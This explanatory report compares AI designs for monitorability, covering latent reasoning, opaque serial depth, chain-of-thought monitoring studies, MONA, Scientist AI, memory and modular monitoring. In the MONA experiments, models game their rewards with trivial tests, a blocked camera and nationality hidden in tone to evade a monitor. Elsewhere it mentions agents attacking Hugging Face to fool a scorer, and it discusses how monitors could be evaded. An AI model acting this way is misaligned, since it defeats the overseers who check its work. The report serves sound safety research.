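*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system called Coconut. A transformer normally uses the numbers from its last layer to choose a word, which becomes the next input. Coconut uses the numbers themselves as the next input instead. Hao and colleagues call each set of numbers a continuous thought. After a fixed number of thoughts, the model goes back to writing words.

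The model had to learn to reason in continuous thoughts from written reasoning. Hao and colleagues first trained it on ordinary worked solutions, then replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. When they skipped these stages, the model did no better at maths than one that answered immediately.

Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On GSM8K, it scored 16.5% without reasoning, 34.1% with six continuous thoughts and 42.9% with written reasoning. On ProsQA, a logic puzzle they designed, it scored 97.0% with continuous thoughts and 77.5% with written reasoning.

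The puzzle gives the model many interlinked statements about made-up categories, and the model has to find the chain that links one thing to another. A model that wrote its steps often committed to a path too early and, when it reached a dead end, invented a link such as "every yumpus is a rempus". A continuous thought can represent several possible paths at once. In one example, a model using continuous thoughts gave its favoured branch a probability of 0.33 after the first thought, but after the second it gave 0.87 to a continuation of a different branch.

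Most of this improvement came from the training schedule. When Hao and colleagues gradually removed the written steps without putting any continuous thoughts in their place, the model still scored 95.5% on the puzzle. The result is therefore only limited evidence that hidden reasoning is better for planning. If it were better, developers would have a strong reason to adopt it. On the maths test, the model without continuous thoughts scored only 21.6%. Continuous thoughts raised that score, but written reasoning was better still.

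### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed a measure for comparing designs like these. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform without producing anything a person can interpret.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth by breaking the model down into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as an addition. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the model can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps. The depth is the number of steps on the longest path from one readable point to the next. Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that performs the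 same calculation. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper limits.

For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the limit is 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, which is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the larger model's limit. Ordinary transformers therefore gain opaque depth slowly as they grow, whereas continuous thoughts multiply it by the number of thoughts.

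These results depend on which parts of the calculation count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues propose a rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material that people can understand, including computer code. It stops counting if developers add symbols with no human meaning, or change the model so that the text encodes its internal numbers. Text still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the training makes it hard to follow.

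Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, using only its architecture and their plans for training and running it. Collingridge thought people at this stage knew too little to choose between technologies. Developers can use the measure to tell which of two designs leaves more room for hidden reasoning, but not how dangerous a model will be.

For an ordinary transformer, Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues work, gives this approximation:

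**depth = layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)**

D is how many numbers each layer passes up for each token, T is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers, where D is 16,384 and T is 131,072, the logarithms are 14 and 17, so each layer contributes 56 + 17 + 17, or 90, steps. The model's depth is therefore 9,000 steps, however much it writes.

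Suppose the developer runs 50 of those layers four times. The model then runs 50 + 50 × 4 = 250 layers for each word. If it has 20 continuous thoughts instead, it runs 20 × 100 = 2,000 layers before it writes anything.

| Version of the model | Layers between readable words | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with written reasoning | 100 | 9,000 |
| 50 layers run four times | 250 | 22,500 |
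| 20 continuous thoughts | 2,000 | 180,000 |

This treats every layer as equally deep and ignores the small calculations that join one loop to the next. It also assumes the looping model starts each word afresh. Geiping and colleagues tried starting each word from the final state of the previous one, which saved one or two loops. In a model that worked this way, hidden reasoning could continue from word to word, and the opaque depth would grow with the length of the answer.

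According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprising if any closed model had more than twice that. The looping model in the example is deeper than the open models but within the range Redwood Research considers plausible for closed ones. Even so, Redwood Research estimates that doubling the depth by looping would match years of growth in ordinary models.

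The measure can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it performs long sequences of trivial calculations, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in the measure's definition. A model that writes gibberish can score low because, by design, the measure doesn't account for what happens to the text in training. Extra depth helps only if the model can use it. Geiping and colleagues' model stopped improving after about 8 to 12 loops when given science questions without worked examples.

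### Why hard tasks may require written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, give two reasons why a chain of thought might show an overseer what a model is doing. First, models often explain their steps even when they could answer without doing so, though later training could weaken this tendency. Second, an ordinary transformer can do long reasoning only by writing some of it down.

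Whether a model has to write down its reasoning matters for safety because the worst things an AI system could do would probably take a lot of planning. Korbak and colleagues give sabotage and a model copying itself out of its developer's control as examples. If such a plan took 200 layers of sequential work, the ordinary model in the example above would have to write part of it down, while the version that loops 50 of its layers could complete it in a single pass.

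Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. Under assumptions that most computer scientists accept, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve certain planning problems. But that result concerns the hardest cases, and a harmful plan might be much easier. A system that controls something important could also do great damage with one quick choice. Korbak and colleagues say it is an open question whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important decisions.

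Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, people may not understand what it writes. Models learn from human text and tend to use words as people do, but reinforcement learning for correct answers rewards any text that helps produce them, whether or not people can understand it. A chain of thought can also omit or misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as one layer of protection among several. They say that a harmless chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe on tasks it could do without writing.

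They therefore advise developers to build tests of monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing, and to publish the results in the documents that accompany each new model. Developers should then use the results when deciding what to train and release, including whether to adopt an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor. If monitorability declines during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version.

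Korbak and colleagues think a developer could reasonably reward approved reasoning steps if doing so made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. The same principle could justify a latent design if it made the model safer in some other way, but not if it only improved performance.

### OpenAI's evaluations

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 such tests in 24 environments, including maths problems, health questions and programming tasks. In each test, another AI model acts as a monitor and tries to work out something about the tested model's behaviour.

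Some evaluations change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and ask the monitor which one the model used. The rest ask the monitor to predict a property of the result, such as whether a programming agent cheated.

In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Monitors also improved faster with extra computation when they could read the reasoning. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. But the results varied by task, and monitorability was very low on a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear.

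OpenAI also tested the fear that reinforcement learning would make written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Over two large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. OpenAI warns that two runs are little evidence and that much larger ones could have a different effect.

The argument for safer designs requires comparing equally capable systems, and another experiment comes close to doing this. OpenAI trained a series of models of increasing depth and width, with the largest using about 100 times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest, and varied how long each one reasoned. A small model that reasoned for a long time could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability only in maths, science and programming.

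Written reasoning also made follow-up questions more useful in these tests. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it questions such as whether it had used the hint. The replies generally helped the monitor, and they helped more when the monitor could also read the reasoning behind them.

These evaluations show that monitoring gets worse when the overseer can't see the text. They don't show that a latent model would be equally hard to monitor, because OpenAI tested only models that reason in text, and an overseer of a latent model could also examine its internal numbers.

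### A direct comparison

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared versions of one small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, that answered immediately, reasoned in writing or reasoned in latent, continuous thoughts. Of the two latent versions, CODI learned to match the internal state of a model that reasoned in writing, while SIM-CoT also had to make each thought correspond to a written step.

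The monitors had to judge whether the model had relied on a hint. Ferreira and colleagues asked each question twice, once normally and once with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020". They counted the model as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. The hints were correct, because the monitors could have spotted a wrong hint from the answer alone. The monitors saw only the version with the hint.

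Some of the monitors read text, and others were probes, small programs that learn to recognise a behaviour from the model's internal numbers. A monitor's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case of reliance above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

Reading the written reasoning worked well on maths, because a model that relied on the hint often contradicted its own working. One response calculated 80 but answered 60. Such mismatches appeared in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of other cases. On everyday questions with several plausible explanations, the figures were 26% and 7%, and reading the reasoning gave no clear advantage. When Ferreira and colleagues created more mismatches by swapping in explanations from other questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

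Probes worked best for most tasks and models. Ferreira and colleagues trained them on one set of questions, then tested them on that set's own test questions and on a different set:

| Type of reasoning | Maths, original set | Maths, different set | Everyday questions, original set | Everyday questions, different set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
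| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On the original sets, the latent models were about as easy to monitor as the model that reasons in writing, and CODI was easier to monitor on everyday questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and how much access the overseer has to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written or latent.

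On the different set of everyday questions, however, the latent models' scores fell by 0.17 and 0.25, while the written model's fell by 0.05. The probe for SIM-CoT did barely better than guessing. This favours written reasoning, because an overseer would constantly face unfamiliar situations, though the same fall didn't occur in maths.

The probes also needed training on labelled examples of the behaviour. Ferreira and colleagues produced these by asking each question with and without the hint, but nobody can do the same for a form of misbehaviour that has not appeared yet. An ordinary language model, given instructions but no such training, scored 0.87 on the different maths set from the written reasoning alone, but only 0.62 on the everyday questions.

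The models in this comparison differ from the most capable systems in important ways. Each latent model had six continuous thoughts and 16 layers, so it did 6 × 16, or 96, layers of hidden computation before answering, about as much as a very large ordinary model does for a single word. The test therefore can't show what happens when a model can use thousands of hidden layers. The problems also took only two or three written steps, and the written maths consisted of bare sums, with no sentences in which a model might mention its reasons.

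The latent models had also learned from written reasoning, which may have made their hidden steps easier to decode than steps a model developed by itself. Ferreira and colleagues had trained all of the models to rely on hints, because some did not do so naturally. They did not test recurrent depth, the method OpenAI has reportedly used in Astra.

Other published research on latent reasoning uses similarly small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and CODI on three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The comparison by Ferreira and colleagues is good evidence that hidden reasoning can sometimes be monitored, but we can't infer much from it about whether an overseer could follow a long plan inside a leading model.

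Better tools might change that. Ferreira and colleagues suggest designing latent models to be monitorable from the start, for example by reserving some continuous thoughts for information an overseer needs, or by mixing written and latent steps. They don't know whether the useful signals would survive reinforcement learning. Redwood Research welcomes work on reading hidden states but doubts it can fully replace written reasoning, and expects it to become less effective as models grow.

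### The performance cost of each design

The small models that researchers have tested are more accurate at maths with written reasoning than with continuous thoughts. Written reasoning raised GPT-2's score on GSM8K by 26.4 percentage points, and Coconut's continuous thoughts raised it by 17.6, or two thirds as much. For the Llama model of 2026, written reasoning added 36.4 points and the latent methods added 30.0 and 30.6, over 80% as much. The models and methods differ, so the smaller gap may not be a trend, but written reasoning could lose its advantage if latent methods keep improving.

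On the everyday questions, the Llama model scored 68.3% when it answered immediately, 64.4% and 66.4% with the latent methods, and 62.9% with written reasoning. All three kinds of reasoning lowered its score, written reasoning the most.

The main benefit of continuous thoughts is speed. On GSM8K, Coconut produced about 8 tokens per question, compared with 25 for written reasoning. On a simpler logic test, it produced 9, compared with about 93. That difference would matter to a company that answers millions of questions a day. Training is harder to speed up, because the model has to finish each thought before it can start the next.

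*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares how much of a model's context (the text and other inputs it has to keep available) these methods use. Written reasoning and continuous thoughts both use more context as the reasoning gets longer. Repeating layers uses none, which could matter for tasks that already involve long documents.

However, *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop is another full pass through the repeated layers, so the time needed to produce a word rises with the number of loops. Standard software also stores a separate set of intermediate results for every loop, which can take more memory than small devices have. Geiping and colleagues found ways to reduce both the time and the memory needed. When the model stopped looping as soon as its output settled, its score on a conversation test fell only from 5.63 to 5.56. Storing the results of just four loops didn't lower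 the score.

Looping and writing take roughly the same amount of computation per layer. In the invented 100-layer model, the three extra loops add 150 layers per word, which is as much work as writing one and a half more words. A developer would therefore choose looping mainly because each loop passes on thousands of numbers, while a written step passes on one word, or because looping saves space in the context. At present, only the companies that train very large models can measure how much these advantages help at that scale.

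Even when all of a model's reasoning is written, keeping it easy to monitor can take extra computation. In OpenAI's experiment, replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer took more computation per answer. Using that extra computation on the large model would have made it slightly more capable but harder to monitor. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax and says developers may have to accept it as they use AI for more important work. OpenAI did not count the extra time users would wait.

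Some uses of looping would add no opaque depth. Redwood Research gives the example of replacing a 120-layer model with one that runs 60 layers twice. The new model still does 120 layers of work between readable words, but it stores only 60 layers. A developer who wanted looping to save memory could use it this way, and the model would need written reasoning as much as before.

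## Do safer designs exist for training, agency and memory?

Developers also have to decide how to train a model on work that is hard to judge, whether a system should pursue goals, how it should keep what it learns after training, and how to arrange knowledge inside it. For each decision, one of the rival designs is arguably safer. Researchers have tested this directly for the first decision, but there is much less evidence on the other three.

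### Training on results that are hard to judge

Outcome-based training works well when a program can check the result, as it can in arithmetic. For many tasks, though, nobody can check the result reliably. A reviewer may miss a flaw in a long program, and a model rewarded according to the reviewer's verdict can learn to hide flaws instead of removing them. Christiano planned to use the alternative, process-based training, which rewards approved steps instead of the result.

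*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was an early comparison of the two methods, using the school maths problems in GSM8K. It measured how often a model's answer was wrong and, when the answer was right, how often the working contained a mistake. People had to check the working because no program could do it reliably.

A model rewarded for final answers and one that imitated human solutions gave wrong answers at similar rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. The difference was larger in the working. Among problems answered correctly, a model that learned from final answers made a mistake in the working 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model that also learned from people's judgements of each step. The checkers often disagreed about what was a mistake, but the model that learned from these judgements did better whether we count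 only mistakes that both checkers reported (0.5% against 2.1%) or all mistakes that either reported (7.1% against 22.8%).

But rewarding final answers was not always harmful. When a model first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers, its working contained mistakes in only 3.7% of the problems it got right. The initial imitation seems to have mattered more than the later reward. Process-based training also took more human effort, since Uesato and colleagues needed 9,856 judgements of individual steps. School maths problems give a model little opportunity to deceive, so the experiment measured reasoning errors but did not test for reward hacking.

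Approving each step may not prevent reward hacking anyway. In most process-based training, the algorithm still passes later rewards back to earlier steps, so a model can learn steps that look good and also set up an undeserved reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed this connection. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and the method works as follows:

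1. The model takes one action, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. An overseer, who can be a person or another model, judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
3. The model receives this approval plus any immediate reward for the action.
4. The training algorithm makes actions with a high total more likely and ignores all rewards from later steps.

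The difference lies in what counts towards the reward for a single action:

**ordinary training: reward now + later rewards**

**MONA: reward now + overseer's approval**

A model can still learn a long plan this way, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps.

An invented example shows how MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking. A model writes some tests and then writes code that has to pass them. The overseer checks only whether the tests are correct, so thorough tests and trivially easy tests both earn 1.0. The code later earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving the easy tests 2.0 and the thorough ones 1.6, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA both choices earn 1.0, so the model gains nothing by making its later work easier, even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick.

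MONA does not solve two other problems. A model can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, and it can still cheat within a single step, for instance by writing code that looks up the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues think developers can catch single-step cheating more easily, provided each step is small enough for someone to evaluate.

The researchers tested the method in three environments where they could recognise the hack even though the overseer could not. The first was a real version of the programming example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then the code, and another copy of the model checked the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For one sorting problem, every test used a list already in order, and the code returned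 the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training than the other model but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately made the data unfair, so that nationality always predicted the correct decision but cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). The MONA model roughly reached this limit, and the ordinarily trained model exceeded it.

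A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost nothing, because the model had learned to signal nationality through tone. In one case it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, since the model still hid nationality in its tone in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

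The third environment was a 4×4 grid where a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but a program that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
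|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These are the clearest numbers for any design in this group, but the approval was unrealistically good. Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from a program that already solved the task perfectly, which no overseer of a hard task would have.

How the overseer decides what to approve also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The trained model learned to sway that copy through tone, and the hack returned. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, who can't use the actual result to improve that judgement.

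Heath tried a more realistic overseer for the grid, made of small models trained to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or the hack. In the best run, the program never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original ones. Because the program could barely do the task, the result is weak evidence about whether it would hack once it had learned to do it.

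Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance on some tasks. When AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, in which they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool a scorer.

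Whether a company would adopt MONA may depend on what the company measures. In the programming environment, a developer who looked only at the training reward would have picked the model that cheated. The developer would also have needed thorough tests to see that picking MONA meant no loss of real performance, and MONA is most useful for tasks where nobody has such tests.

### Prediction without goals

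MONA changes how a system learns to act, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks people could get many of the benefits of AI from a system that doesn't act at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use the theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help scientists do research, companies check the actions that AI agents propose, and developers build more capable AI.

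The design should reduce the risk that a system acquires goals nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues see two ways this could happen today. A model trained to continue human text may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and one rewarded for pleasing people may learn to influence them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how developers could avoid both. Developers would first rewrite the training data. If a source says that a drug works, the data would record that the source said so. Only evidence such as direct measurements and proofs would count as fact. The predictor would then have to estimate whether the drug works, as one possible explanation of why the source said it does. A user could ask what is true without getting a prediction of what people would say.

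Developers would then train the predictor on a fixed dataset, and nothing that happened because of its answers could affect that training. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. It excludes rewards for user approval or for results in the world, as well as choosing between two versions by their performance after release. This rule is stricter than MONA's, because MONA still rewards a model for choosing actions.

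Ordinary code would handle everything else. Before releasing an answer, the code would use the predictor to estimate how likely the answer was to cause certain kinds of harm, and would withhold it if the risk was too high. People could inspect the code to see what it was designed to achieve.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which would cause serious harm despite this check:

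**chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R**

Before any training, all possible predictors can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

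Those values are invented, and the usefulness of the result depends entirely on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many false answers that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. Both arguments are reasonable, but the worry that goal-seeking can arise by accident in a very capable system is a worry that C is large. Bengio and colleagues accept that goal-seeking could in principle survive in whatever the predictor can't put into words, but argue that it would need a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises.

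Little of this exists as working software. The 2026 paper specifies what the program that rewrites the data has to do, but it doesn't supply a finished algorithm. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is co-president, lists three papers on its research page, and none reports a trained Scientist AI. The only experimental one studied existing language models, which could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal numbers. In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

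So no one has measured how much safer the design is or how much performance it gives up. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true of predictions, a customer who wants a task done will compare the predictor with an agent that does it. Every action would also require at least one more query to the predictor, which takes time and computing power.

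The most common objection is that users will turn the predictor into an agent. A short program could use it to predict the result of each of a thousand possible actions, carry out the action with the best predicted result, and repeat. Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools suggests that somebody would soon write this program.

Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and LawZero says that agentic extensions are part of its current research. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which a program proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the consequences. The hope is that the goals would be written in code people can read, and that an honest predictor would block the dangerous actions.

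That would be an improvement over an agent with hidden goals, but the formal argument doesn't cover it. The argument leaves out deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built around the predictor, and harm from honest mistakes. Searching through many actions makes honest mistakes more dangerous. Suppose each proposed action has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful and wrongly passing the check. Someone who considers ten actions has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such an action, while a program that considers 10,000 has about a 63% chance. If the harmful action also has the best predicted result, the program will choose it. An honest predictor is therefore not enough to make an agent safe, though the objection doesn't show that the predictor has hidden goals.

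### Keeping new knowledge after training

A system that works for a company for months needs to remember what it learns there. Developers can store this knowledge by changing the model's weights (its parameters), or they can leave the weights unchanged and have the model write notes that it reads when needed, as the residents of Smallville do.

Notes should be easier to oversee than changes to a model's weights. Someone can read a file, correct a mistaken entry, or restore last week's version. A change to the weights is usually spread over a very large number of parameters, and nobody can simply look up which ones store a particular lesson. Changing the weights also makes earlier safety tests less informative, because the developer tested a different model. New notes can change a system's behaviour just as much, but an overseer can at least read what was added.

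However, the loan experiment shows that people can read a note and still miss what it conveys. The summary was in effect a note from the model to itself, and under ordinary training it conveyed the applicant's nationality undetected by a monitor that was checking for it. A developer who rewards a model for how well its notes help with later tasks would create the same incentive. MONA removed the hidden signal because the later decision no longer affected the reward for writing the summary. The safety of written memory may therefore depend on how developers train the model that writes it.

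The experiment didn't compare notes with changes to the weights, so the claim that notes are safer still rests on an argument about what an overseer can see. Researchers could test the claim directly by teaching the same lessons to two copies of a model, one through its weights and one through notes, until they performed equally well. They could then add some harmful lessons to each copy and count how many an overseer found and removed. Comparing how accurately the copies recall facts wouldn't show which is safer.

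Notes also have drawbacks. The model has to find the right one, and reading it takes up part of the context. A skill may be hard to put into words, unlike a fact such as a customer's address, so a developer who wanted a system to improve with practice would have more reason to change the weights.

A developer can also have the system remember nothing between questions. Scientist AI works this way, and Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to carry out a plan that depends on remembering earlier answers. New observations would reach the system only by being added to the data for the next training run. People could check the data and test the new version before using it, but the system could not learn while in use.

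### Confining dangerous knowledge to separable parts

Changes to the weights can be confined to part of the model. Many language models already contain groups of parallel parts, called experts, and a component called a router saves computing power by sending each word through only a few of them. But the experts usually specialise in superficial features of the text, so researchers can learn little about what the model is doing from which experts are active.

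Modular safety designs make each part of a model specialise in a subject. Developers label the training data so that examples about virology, for instance, mainly adjust the part set aside for virology. After training, they can remove that part for users who don't need it, which should reduce misuse. Or they can leave it in place and monitor when the model uses it, which should help an overseer notice dangerous behaviour even when the model writes nothing down.

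Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, report that two existing methods, SGTM and GRAM, have confined knowledge in this way in small models. They put the performance penalty of methods like SGTM at around 6%. Those experiments mostly concern removing a capability, whereas Watts and Sokol are more interested in monitoring.

Their own proposal, published in November 2026, is untested. Text would first pass through a general section that does most of the planning. A router would then send each word to either a general module or a specialist module for a subject such as virology or hacking. A final section would turn the result into an answer. Within the general sections, separate experts would handle skills such as deception, long-term planning and avoiding detection.

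A monitor would record which parts the model used for each word. Watts and Sokol think the most worrying sign would be a dangerous subject combined with strategic skills, such as heavy use of the virology module along with the experts for deception and planning. The developer could then switch off the module, require permission for further actions or call in a person. If the skill exists only in that module, the model can't use it without the monitor recording it. Reading this record should also be cheap, whereas having another model read the chain of thought can add 20% to the cost of running a system, according to Watts and Sokol.

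The proposal could fail in several ways. Knowledge could leak into the shared sections, where the model could use it without setting off the monitor. A model might combine harmless knowledge, such as general chemistry and planning, into something dangerous. Reinforcement learning could gradually move skills out of their modules. The monitor's signal will also be noisy, because a model may use its deception experts for harmless tasks, such as checking whether a web page is misleading. As with interpretability tools, penalising the model for triggering the monitor could teach it to evade the monitor.

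Watts and Sokol suggest five experiments on small models. In one, researchers would remove a module and check that its skill disappears while others survive. In another, they would penalise the model for using a module and see whether the skill disappears or moves elsewhere. The second is the harder test, because if the skill moves, the monitor would be tracking the wrong part of the model. Watts and Sokol would count a performance loss below 10% as a good first result.

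Companies might find this design easier to accept than Scientist AI, since many of their models already have experts and routers. But it probably works best if they build it in from the start, so a company would have to commit to it before training a large model, based only on small experiments.

### The evidence, from strongest to weakest

The case for safer training is the strongest of the four because only the experiments on training measured how often rival designs misbehaved. Separable parts come second. Researchers have shown that they can confine knowledge to one part of a small model, but not that a monitor can use this to catch a model planning harm. Scientist AI comes third because it has the most detailed argument but no trained system to test it on. Readable memory comes last because its case is the least developed and the loan experiment found information hidden in readable text.

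| Safer design | Measured | Argued |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based training, including MONA | Fewer mistakes in maths working; no multi-step hacking in three small environments | That it works for very capable models with imperfect overseers |
| Separable parts | Confined knowledge in small models, as Watts and Sokol report | That use of the parts reveals dangerous plans |
| Scientist AI | Nothing yet on a trained system | That training is very unlikely to produce hidden goals |
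| Readable notes | No difference in safety; one related result shows that text can hide information | That overseers can find and remove harmful lessons more easily |

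## Do early technical choices last?

Even a design with strong evidence behind it reduces risk only while developers keep using it, so the argument for choosing among designs depends on early leads lasting. Economists have debated since the 1980s how often such leads last in other industries, and why.

### How a small lead can become permanent

Many technologies improve as more people use them, because engineers find the faults, users build up skills, and suppliers make compatible parts. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled competition between two such technologies, A and B. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses one technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but the payoff from each technology rises with the number of people who have already adopted it.

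Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with small numbers:

| Type of adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally prefers A | 10 + 0.1 × adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × adopters of B |
| Naturally prefers B | 8 + 0.1 × adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × adopters of B |

At first, everyone follows their own preference. When A is 20 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 2 points, which cancels out the other group's preference for B. If people choose the more popular technology when the payoffs are equal, everyone who arrives after that picks A, and each choice extends the lead.

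Until one side is 20 ahead, the lead rises and falls like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. If A and B start level, each has a 50% chance of winning, and it takes 400 adoptions on average for one to win. Each adopter in A's lead raises A's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. If each adoption added 0.2 to the payoff instead of 0.1, a lead of 10 would be enough to win. That would take 100 adoptions on average, and each adopter in A's lead would raise its chance by 5 points. When a technology improves quickly with use, people have less time to influence the outcome, but each early choice matters more.

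This influence depends on an even split in preferences. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation of the model, also covers the case where one type of adopter is more common. Suppose B is the safer design, and compare a field in which half of developers naturally prefer it with one in which 45% do:

| Head start for the safer design | Chance that it wins if 50% prefer it | Chance that it wins if 45% prefer it |
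|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 75% | 13% |
| 15 | 87.5% | 37% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

If only 45% of developers prefer the safer design, it has a 13% chance of winning even with a head start of 10, which is halfway to lock-in. People who think performance decides which design developers adopt could therefore accept Arthur's model, adding only that most developers prefer the better-performing design from the start.

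A worse technology can also win in this model. In Puffert's second example, also from Arthur, everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. This makes A worth slightly more to the second person, who also chooses it, and so on. Each person takes the better option available at the time, but after 100 people have chosen A, its total value to them is 1,495. If they had all chosen B, the total would have been 1,885.

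Technologies that improve with use don't always produce lock-in. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, says that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption eventually run out. They can also coexist when they suit different users. The ring and the mule, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, shared the market until the 1920s. The mule was less efficient but could handle a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades. If two AI designs divided the market like this, the safer one would reduce risk only in the uses where it was adopted.

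### Light-water reactors

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) illustrates the theory with the history of nuclear power. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool their fuel, dominate the market, though Cowan reports that they are reputed to be inferior to other types. He attributes their success largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and spent heavily on developing it for submarines. Light water had a large head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors, and it was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready.

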